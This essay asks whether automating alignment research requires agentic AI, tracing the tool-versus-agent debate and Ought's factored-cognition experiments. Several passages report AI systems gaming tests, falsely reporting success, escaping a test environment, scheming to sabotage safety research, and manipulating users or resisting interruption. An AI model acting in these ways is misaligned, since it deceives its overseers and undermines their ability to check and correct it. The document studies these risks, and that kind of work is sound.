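# Does automating alignment research require agentic AI?

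## What alignment research involves and what makes a system an agent

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on checking that they do. AI companies plan to have AI do much of this work, and have begun to do so. Most of their plans rely on agents. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions, over many steps, to reach a goal. On a research project, it might pick an experiment, run it, look at the result and decide what to try next, for hours or days. Other researchers would rather use predictors, which return probabilities or answers to questions and take no other action, and have people do the rest. To judge between these views, it helps to know what tasks the research involves and what an agent has that a predictor lacks.

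### One project and its tasks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis. Several changes to the model's fine-tuning (the further training that turns a general text model into an assistant) had each looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

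Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a model became sycophantic after fine-tuning, and to fix it. The researcher first chooses a question. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked at which stage of training sycophancy arises rather than how to remove it. The researcher then reads earlier work, which mostly blamed preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Few researchers had compared this stage with the ones before it. Next, the researcher forms rival hypotheses. Sycophancy might come from pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, or from supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. It might also pass from one model to another through preference data that look neutral, an effect that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive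 Preference Optimization* (2026) documents.

Yang and colleagues took three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on every copy, checking whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and whether it protects the self-image of people who ask for advice. The code for these tests is not difficult, but running it caused unexpected problems, as it usually does. Copies from before fine-tuning often generated extra questions, and the team had to filter out these outputs by searching for telltale phrases.

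Interpreting the result is harder. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the behaviour comes from the earlier stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 open checkpoints and found two behaviours with different origins. Models defer to a claim in the prompt even before fine-tuning, but they rarely drop an answer in response to an objection until after fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the figures from Yang and colleagues, whose models gave way to objections more often before fine-tuning (59% to 78%) than after it. The discrepancy may come from how each team put objections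 to models that had never learned to hold a conversation. Researchers need to find the cause before they base a fix on either result.

The last task is to judge whether a finding matters. Before OpenAI released its update, automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide which evidence should count for more. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

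| Task | What a question-answerer could do | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Rank candidate questions | Notice the problem, commit time and money |
| Reading | Nearly all of it | Supply the papers |
| Forming hypotheses | List them and estimate how likely each is | Very little |
| Designing an experiment | Propose a design and predict the result | Approve it |
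| Writing code | Write it out as text | Put it in place |
| Running and repairing | Diagnose an error from a description | Start runs, watch them, change things, start again |
| Interpreting the result | Give probabilities for rival explanations | Bring the data, ask follow-up questions |
| Judging whether it matters | Advise | Decide, and answer for the decision |

Only running and repairing consists mainly of action, and even there a person could follow the system's advice, though this takes human time. Staff at the AI company Anthropic used to work this way, copying snippets of code from a chatbot into their editors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code per engineer began to climb in 2025, when its Claude models started to run code themselves, and climbed faster in 2026, when they started to work alone for longer stretches. Anthropic concedes that lines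 of code overstate the gain. Agents are also better at some parts of the work than others. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to company figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeed at 79% of the checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

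### Results that people can and cannot check

How far people can rely on automated research depends on how well they can check it, which varies widely within the field. Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), separates empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research, such as the sycophancy project, resembles ordinary science in that experiments expose bad ideas, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research can be tested by few experiments, so people check it mainly by thinking the argument through, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method. One conceptual question is whether a fix that works on today's models would also work on a much more capable model that deliberately misleads its supervisors. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical research, partly because he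 expects it to produce better ways of evaluating everything else.

A research task is outcome-gradable if a computer can score the result without expert judgement. The term comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), in which AI agents worked on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, with success measured by a single number. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people agree on whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, so that reviewers approve wrong answers without noticing.

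Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that alignment research has more of these fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable. Developers can measure capability directly. But nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it will, so alignment researchers use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues also consider steering a whole body of research a fuzzy task.

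An entirely empirical project can include both outcome-gradable and fuzzy tasks. In a project on sycophancy, for example, lowering a model's score on a test is outcome-gradable, but deciding whether the test captures what harms users is fuzzy. Even tasks that look clear-cut involve small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results.

### Agency as a matter of degree

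LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop non-agentic AI, does not sort systems into agents and non-agents. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as resting on three pillars, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight. A language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.
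- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer some states of the world to others and to favour behaviour that brings them about. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its observations prefers nothing, but if its designers give one category double weight, it has a preference of a simple kind.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

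A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances and goals. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three substantially lowers the risk. An intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world without affordances, and a system without goals has no reason to use its affordances in any particular direction. In practice, any useful system has some affordances because people act on its answers, so LawZero tries to limit goals as well as actions.

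*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also puts agency on a spectrum, but its four conditions are interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity (having goals that guide behaviour). Autonomy is how much of a task a system does without a person choosing, correcting or approving steps. It is worth treating separately from the pillars because a company can change it without changing the model.

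Research projects also require persistence over time, because an investigator has to remember what has already failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that goal-directedness needs a persistent state, since a system must keep track of a goal to pursue it. However, that state can be stored outside the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), research agents began every round of work in a fresh session and continued from a file of earlier attempts and scores.

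The file is part of what engineers call a scaffold, which is ordinary code that surrounds a model and determines its prompts, its tools and what happens to its outputs. A scaffold can supply affordances and goals as well as memory. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask a predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have a program carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. The combination would behave as an agent even though the predictor itself was unchanged. How agentic a research system is therefore depends on the whole arrangement, including the people in it.

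### Initiative, taste and long projects

Good human researchers combine initiative, research taste and the ability to do long-horizon work, so people tend to imagine an AI researcher with all three. But an AI system can have some of these without the others. Initiative means starting on something nobody requested. Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Long-horizon work consists of many steps over hours or days, where later steps depend on earlier results.

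LawZero's planned predictor, Scientist AI, would have knowledge but no initiative of its own. If two theories fit all the evidence equally well, it would average their predictions and would not seek an experiment to distinguish them. A person who wanted such an experiment could still ask it which one would be most informative.

A model that is good at long tasks may still be poor at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had a strong preference within each pair after discussion, and the test measured how often models chose the same proposal. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both rank among the best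 models on general tests of agentic work. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Researchers also often disagree with each other about which proposal is better. Before discussion, and with less confident judgments included, their agreement was only 53%.

Anthropic's own records show a similar gap. By April 2026, its best Claude model had achieved a speed-up of about 52 times on a piece of training code, in a task where the goal and the measure of success were fixed in advance. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals.

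A model can also have research taste without being able to act. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The human choices at these moments had room for improvement, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. But the models made their suggestions just by answering a question, so a predictor can pick the next step when a person asks, even though this sounds like a central part of what an agent does.

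### The two positions

The strong argument for agents is that alignment research can't be automated without them. Experiments go wrong in unforeseen ways, each step depends on details of the one before, and a person who has to relay every question and carry out every answer is still doing much of the research. The moderate argument grants that people could work with a predictor but holds that agents are faster, perhaps by enough to decide the outcome. Speed might matter that much because, as Carlsmith argues, if AI accelerates the development of more capable systems while safety work depends on slow and scarce human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time. He therefore wants to reach an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which he defines as AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This definition leaves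 open whether the AI must also run the experiments.

The strong claim for predictors is that a good enough one, together with people and ordinary software, could do whatever an agent would do. A more common claim is that predictors could provide most of the benefit of agents at much less risk, even if the work went more slowly. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to speed up science in general, screen the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help people build more capable AI safely.

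The moderate positions largely agree on what predictors can do, but differ over how much time the human steps take and how dangerous agents are. An agent that runs its own experiments has access to code, computers and sometimes the models under study, and its developers have to trust its goals. The worst case is scheming, in which a system strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. If the first generation is scheming, it can sabotage the research on its successors, and the problem carries over to later generations. Current models already misbehave in simpler ways. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of cases.

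Removing an agent's goals would address sabotage more directly than honest error. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside for most of their argument and still expect automated research to mislead people, because training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers. This effect does not depend on a system's ability to act, so a system that only answers questions could also learn the reviewers' mistakes on fuzzy tasks, and the reviewers would struggle to notice.

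## The tool AI dispute, 2012 to 2021

The idea of an AI that advises people and leaves the action to them is older than today's language models. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers and essayists argued over whether such a system could be as capable as an agent, and whether it would be safer. For most of that time they had nothing close to one to study, so they reasoned from ordinary software, mathematics and thought experiments.

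### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. This research group worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected an AGI to pursue goals, and wanted a theory for making those goals "Friendly", or compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that the group assumed an AGI would be an agent. He suggested it might instead work like ordinary software such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

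According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this separation and guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence in general would too.

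Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an earlier exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, sketches the program. It works out what the user wants, uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step was beyond what people and computers could do at the time.

His proposal already included automated alignment research, though not under that name. He expected a tool-AGI to be so helpful with the problem of Friendly AI that it could make all earlier theory irrelevant. He thought researchers could examine its reasoning without fear of deliberate deception, and could safely test a set of goals before giving them to an agent.

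Some critics had told Karnofsky that an AGI would have to come from an AI rewriting its own code. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and still be a tool. Others pointed out that a system has to collect data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would take its data as given and, if more would help, output what to collect and why. People could later drop some reviews of these suggestions, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that the process worked. He also considered that somebody might build an agent anyway to win a race. In that case, he argued, the world would need security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness.

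### Oracles, plans and explanations

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) had studied a similar idea in *Thinking inside the box*. They called it an Oracle AI, one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They examined several ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Karnofsky complained that they had imagined an agent locked in a box, whereas his tool would have no goals. In LawZero's terms, an oracle has few affordances but may have goals, while a tool is supposed to have few affordances and no goals.

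The distinction matters because many of the dangers of oracles come from their having goals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern lists several from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle with the goal of answering correctly might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. A system without that goal has no reason to do either, although a malicious owner could still misuse it.

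Even before Karnofsky's essay, Yudkowsky had argued that a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan what to learn and find good answers among a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague. Yudkowsky's reply later in 2012 was more concrete. He pointed out that no program can go through every possible action, and that even Google Maps does not check every route. Programs rely on shortcuts, which affect the answers they find. One of his examples was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. They could not have done this with the brain's built-in planning abilities alone, so they did mathematics and invented a new algorithm. A tool that outperformed them would also have to do original research and write its own code.

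The example supports the claim that a powerful tool needs to search cleverly. It is weaker evidence that the tool needs goals about the world, because a program that solves the cube searches only for short sequences of moves.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a tool's advice. If a chess program recommends a move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If designers rewarded the tool for plans that users understand or like, it could learn to choose explanations for their effect on the user. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans, one to cure all diseases and the other to kill everyone. People would reject the second if the tool described it plainly, but Armstrong has warned that a summary could leave out a serious drawback or present it attractively. This is a problem for alignment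 research, where people already misjudge some fuzzy tasks, but an agent's work needs checking too. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but he objected to treating it as the obvious one.

Another worry was that tools would not remain tools. Tallinn had anticipated the loop that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a simple "master" program acts on a predictor's answers. In his example, the program asks the predictor which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a program would probably turn his tool into an agent, but he was more afraid of a person using the tool to take over the world. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argued that the tool's own advice could also turn it into an agent. The best plans make good use of the owner's resources, and one of the most powerful is the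 AI itself, so the tool might recommend letting the AI act. These arguments suggest that people can easily turn a good tool into an agent, which is a serious safety concern, but they give no example of a research task that the tool could not have helped with beforehand.

### The economic argument for agents

Gwern's essay makes the most thorough case that agents will outcompete tools. Its economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps become faster. If people account for a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed.

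How much human involvement slows the work therefore depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose one round of experiments on sycophancy takes ten hours, nine to train and test a model and one for a researcher to read the results and choose the next run. Removing the researcher would make the work about 11% faster. If better hardware cut the nine hours to one, removing the researcher would double the speed. So the pressure to take people out of the process grows as AI gets faster, even if people work at the same speed as before.

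Gwern also expects people to contribute less over time. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the players picked among them. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings. People who supervise a good system can also lose their skills, as drivers do when they follow a navigation device, and may eventually approve whatever it suggests.

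These are good reasons to expect that companies will choose agents, but they don't show that companies must. Chess and trading also have clear measures of success, games won and money made, so everyone can see when the human has become a burden. Some alignment research is outcome-gradable in this way, and Gwern's argument is nearly as strong there. On fuzzy tasks, people may be slow and unreliable, but there is no clear measure to show that the system would do better without them.

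Gwern also argues that advice is only a substitute for what people really want. People use directions from Google Maps, for example, because they want to be at their destination. This claim fits research less well because people often want an answer from it, though they still want it soon. Tallinn had predicted that groups with rival tools would face pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed, but thought that the first reckless owner of such a tool would probably win anyway, whether or not the tool became an agent.

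### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues, more ambitiously, that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions. Gwern offers a short proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern acknowledges that the proof allows the two to be equally good. The proof also doesn't account for risk, although an agent's additional options include harmful ones.

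Gwern argues that agents have an advantage by going through the choices that a learning system can make. While computing an answer, a neural network can use attention mechanisms to focus on the relevant parts of its input and can decide how long to keep computing. During training, a program can select the examples and adjust how much the network changes after each one. Another program can search for better network designs. A system can also experiment on its surroundings. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then played against itself and reached positions that never appeared in those games. Gwern credits this self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level.

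The benefit is easiest to calculate when a system chooses its data. In passive learning, the learner takes whatever examples it gets, while in active learning it asks for the ones it expects to be most informative. Suppose researchers want to know how much of the fine-tuning data must be flattering examples before a model starts abandoning correct answers. For simplicity, assume there is a sharp threshold between 0% and 100% and that tests are always accurate. Each test needs a new training run.

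A passive approach would pick the shares at random in advance. After *n* runs, the gap between the closest results on either side of the threshold averages about 2/*n* of the whole range. Narrowing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 2,000 runs. An active approach starts at 50%. If the model abandons correct answers there, the threshold is lower and the next run uses 25%; otherwise it uses 75%. Every run halves the remaining range, so after ten runs it is 100/2¹⁰, or just under 0.1 percentage points. In general, reaching an error of ε takes a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε, but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Gwern takes this comparison from a 2010 survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles.

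Few real problems are this convenient, because tests are noisy and behaviour often changes gradually. A sensible researcher would also at least space the runs evenly, which would reduce the number from 2,000 to 999. Some of the other adaptive methods in Gwern's essay improve on simple designs by more like 50%. Still, choosing each experiment based on the last one's result can clearly save a lot of work.

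It is much less clear that an agent has to choose the runs. A person can follow the rule "test the midpoint" by hand. For harder problems, a researcher could consult a predictor, much as Karnofsky had proposed for data collection. Good choices also reduce the work of human approval, since ten runs need far fewer decisions than 2,000. The drawback is delay, because the 2,000 runs could all take place at once with enough computers, while each of the ten has to wait for the one before. If the researcher takes a day to respond each time, the search lasts more than a week. A simple program could remove these delays by applying the midpoint rule itself, but most research has no such rule. In 2026, researchers began to test directly how much agents gain from freedom to choose their own steps.

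Gwern's list also combines very different kinds of choices. An attention mechanism's choices affect what the network computes. Training adjusts the mechanism to improve the network's predictions, and does not reward it for changing anything else. In Gwern's YouTube example, the company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its choices. According to the lead author of that work, this was the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and it came from leading users towards "a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The new system did better because it took account of its influence on people, but a system can choose its own computations without a goal of this kind.

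Bostrom thought that a system that chooses how to calculate might nevertheless come to choose actions in the world. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he argues that a sophisticated search for a solution may include planning the search itself. The software might then produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. This is dangerous only if the search considers actions in the world as well as ways to calculate, and the system can carry those actions out. LawZero's later answer is to keep the real-world effects of a predictor's outputs from influencing its training. Gwern considered the danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text, proved able to imitate agents.

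### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single system. Bostrom had argued that specialised software could not replace general intelligence, because an economy has too many tasks and they would change before programmers had covered them all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler replied that developing software is itself a set of tasks that AI can take over one at a time. Some systems would propose designs, others would train or test them, and the products would include better systems for each of these jobs. AI could therefore speed up its own development without one agent in charge. Drexler called these systems services. Each would have a bounded task and limited time and resources, and people would decide what to ask for.

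In the sycophancy project, one service could read earlier papers, another could list hypotheses, and a third could carry out a run that a researcher had approved. The third would need to watch for errors and repair them, so it would be an agent to some degree. But its task would end with the run, and it would have no goal concerning the project's findings. Drexler's model is therefore an argument against needing one agent with a long-term goal, but it allows for many small agents.

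The services still have to work together. Researchers could carry every result from one service to the next, but that would bring back the delays Gwern describes. If a program does it instead, and chooses each service according to what will best advance the project, the combination begins to look like the single agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

Gwern summarises Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. The prediction about narrowness looks weaker now that one language model can read papers, write code and criticise designs, although developers can still give it one bounded task at a time. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, Drexler clarifies that he takes for granted the importance of concerns about the danger from agents.

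### Ngo and Yudkowsky on solving alignment

In September 2021, in a conversation on the chat platform Discord, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky about using AI for alignment research. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, after which others would be able to destroy the world with it. One of the first groups would have to use its AGI to prevent this, which he called a pivotal act. Ngo suggested that the act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

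Yudkowsky replied that this was a particularly dangerous choice, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo saw alignment research as solving intellectual problems. He thought that a system trained mainly to predict could understand the world better than people do and still lack much of what people use to pursue goals. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce true AGI.

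He argued that difficult problems share a structure, in which the solver searches for something that will lead to a high-scoring result. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which produces one that can also drive blue cars, whether its developers want that or not. Similarly, a system that can search well enough to solve alignment might be very close to one that can search for ways to take over the world.

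The two then compared alignment research with mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it possible that a non-agentic system could prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search directed by an outer program. He thought science would be harder, because people would have to understand and judge the solutions, and the system would have to form hypotheses about the real world. The system would probably also have to search for experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true, which Yudkowsky considered a form of planning.

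This argument comes closer than any other in the dispute to showing that alignment research needs agency, because it concerns the content of the work and not its speed. It shows that designing experiments requires reasoning about causes and effects. The further claim, that a system able to do this well will tend to acquire goals or come close to it, depends on what Yudkowsky called deep problem-solving patterns, which he admitted he had had little success in explaining.

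Ngo answered that these abilities come in degrees. He argued that good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company does. Evolution did very little to adapt human brains to science, so an AI with Einstein's ability at science should be easier to build than one with equal ability at taking over the world. He also thought that a system would be unlikely to develop a model of itself unless its training favoured it. He imagined an AI scientist that had learned from experiments lasting hours or days, and that might be excellent at finding patterns in the data but lose track of its task if it ran for a month.

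Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one. Developers have since got around the limit more simply by storing an agent's memory outside the model, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did.

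Later that month, Ngo argued in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less general ability than people had expected to be necessary. This is a reason to doubt claims that a task requires a full agent, though chess does not involve forming hypotheses about the real world. Yudkowsky has kept to his position. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. That model could run commands on a computer and had been trained by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems, so the case is better evidence about training for results than about prediction.

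In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that did science only on data it had not helped to produce might be more dangerous than one that did pure mathematics, but less dangerous than an active scientist. He dismissed this option because he could see no pivotal act it could perform. Most alignment research has more modest aims than a pivotal act. In much of the sycophancy project, people could choose and run the experiments while the AI interpreted the results. Once the AI also recommends the next experiment, it is planning in Yudkowsky's sense, even if a person starts the run. Ngo would regard this as a small amount of planning, but Yudkowsky argued that the amount matters less than the abilities a system needs to plan at all.

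## Ought's research assistants and supervision of reasoning steps

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much agency a system needs to solve a hard problem. By then Ought, a small non-profit, was testing a way to work on hard problems without giving any one system the whole problem. Its researchers wanted machine learning to help with questions whose answers can't be tested quickly, including how to deal with advanced AI. They hoped to divide such a question into pieces small enough that a person or a model could answer each one without knowing what the rest were for.

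### One question, many answerers

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small ones that people or models can answer and check separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to another 100, the answer can draw on about 2,500 hours of thought, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

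Suppose the question is whether preference training caused most of a model's sycophancy. The first answerer cannot see the model or the test results, and so asks three smaller questions. Two of these are still too large, and their answerers divide them again. With invented figures, the tree might look like this:

| Question | What the answerer sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did preference training cause most of the sycophancy? | The next three questions and their answers | Probably not |
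| How often did the model drop a correct answer before preference training? | 100 verdicts of "yes" or "no" | 46 times in 100 |
| How often did it do so afterwards? | Another 100 verdicts | 50 times in 100 |
| Did both tests use the same questions and objections? | The two lists of prompts | Yes |
| Did the model drop a correct answer in this conversation? (asked 200 times) | One conversation and the correct answer | Yes or no |

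Each answerer passes its answer back up. Two answerers count the verdicts, and the first answerer then divides 46 by 50, finds that 92% of the behaviour was there before preference training, and answers the original question. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can check the verdict on any single conversation.

A predictor could act as every answerer in this tree, with ordinary code passing the messages. None of the answerers needs initiative or a long memory. Somebody still has to train the model and run the tests, and the first answerer has to think of the right questions. Suppose a model had invented extra questions, as some did for Yang and colleagues. An answerer who saw one such conversation would probably just give a verdict on it, and nobody else in the tree would learn that something was wrong.

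Ought also wanted the trees as training data. The only concrete way its researchers knew to turn careful thinking into examples for a model was to record people doing it in small, explicit steps. A model could learn to imitate the steps, and many copies of it could then work through larger trees than any group of people could. This was a central part of alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for making AI more capable while keeping it aligned.

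### Experiments with people

Language models in 2018 were too weak for this, so Ought recruited people. Ought (2018), a progress update, describes seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and similar organisations. In six of them, the group answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each participant saw one small part of the work at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could either answer the question in it or divide that question into smaller ones.

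Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the difficult part.

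In a second experiment, called Relay, programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles, each working for ten minutes before handing the notes and code to the next player. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in about 48 hours of work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the longest chain, which lasted 41 turns, players never fixed a mistake in a single line of code because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the error. One player later recalled spending entire turns reading ten pages of notes, but made good progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

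Relay is weak evidence about factored cognition. Fifteen of the 40 problems never had a chain of more than five people, some players could not have solved the puzzles even without the relay format, and everyone could see all the earlier work. But it was Ought's only experiment in which people wrote and repaired code, as alignment researchers do, and the short turns caused the most trouble during repair.

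Ought then switched from producing answers to evaluating them, because interesting tasks had needed enormous trees and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Checking a finished Sudoku, for example, is easier than solving one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a design in which a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One defended the right answer, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong one. Nobody could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to each, and a new judge chose between those in the same way.

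The trees still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 195 assignments, without producing a verdict. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but the players mostly found tricks specific to this game. Ought said it had not shown that the method worked reliably.

In its next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought cut the trees down to two levels. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that might undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

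With 49 arguments, this procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the rule for combining the estimates after seeing the results, and another plausible rule would have lowered the accuracy to 55%. The experiment also could not establish whether two levels of argument worked better than one.

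The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats", but the evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. In other arguments, each smaller claim was plausible but together they did not support the conclusion, and the judges missed the gap. Today's models can read a whole review at once, which removes the artificial limit in these experiments. But the evidence on an alignment question may still be spread over hundreds of experiments, and judges who each see only one of them could fail in the same way.

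### Rewarding steps instead of results

*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, makes the general case for this approach. It contrasts two ways of building AI. With outcome-based supervision, developers measure the final result and adjust everything inside the system to improve that result. With process-based supervision, they train or check the system on its reasoning steps. For example, a business adviser trained on outcomes would learn from which products later made money, while one trained on process would learn from which decisions looked good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand.

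People already trust some work for this reason. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes do it.

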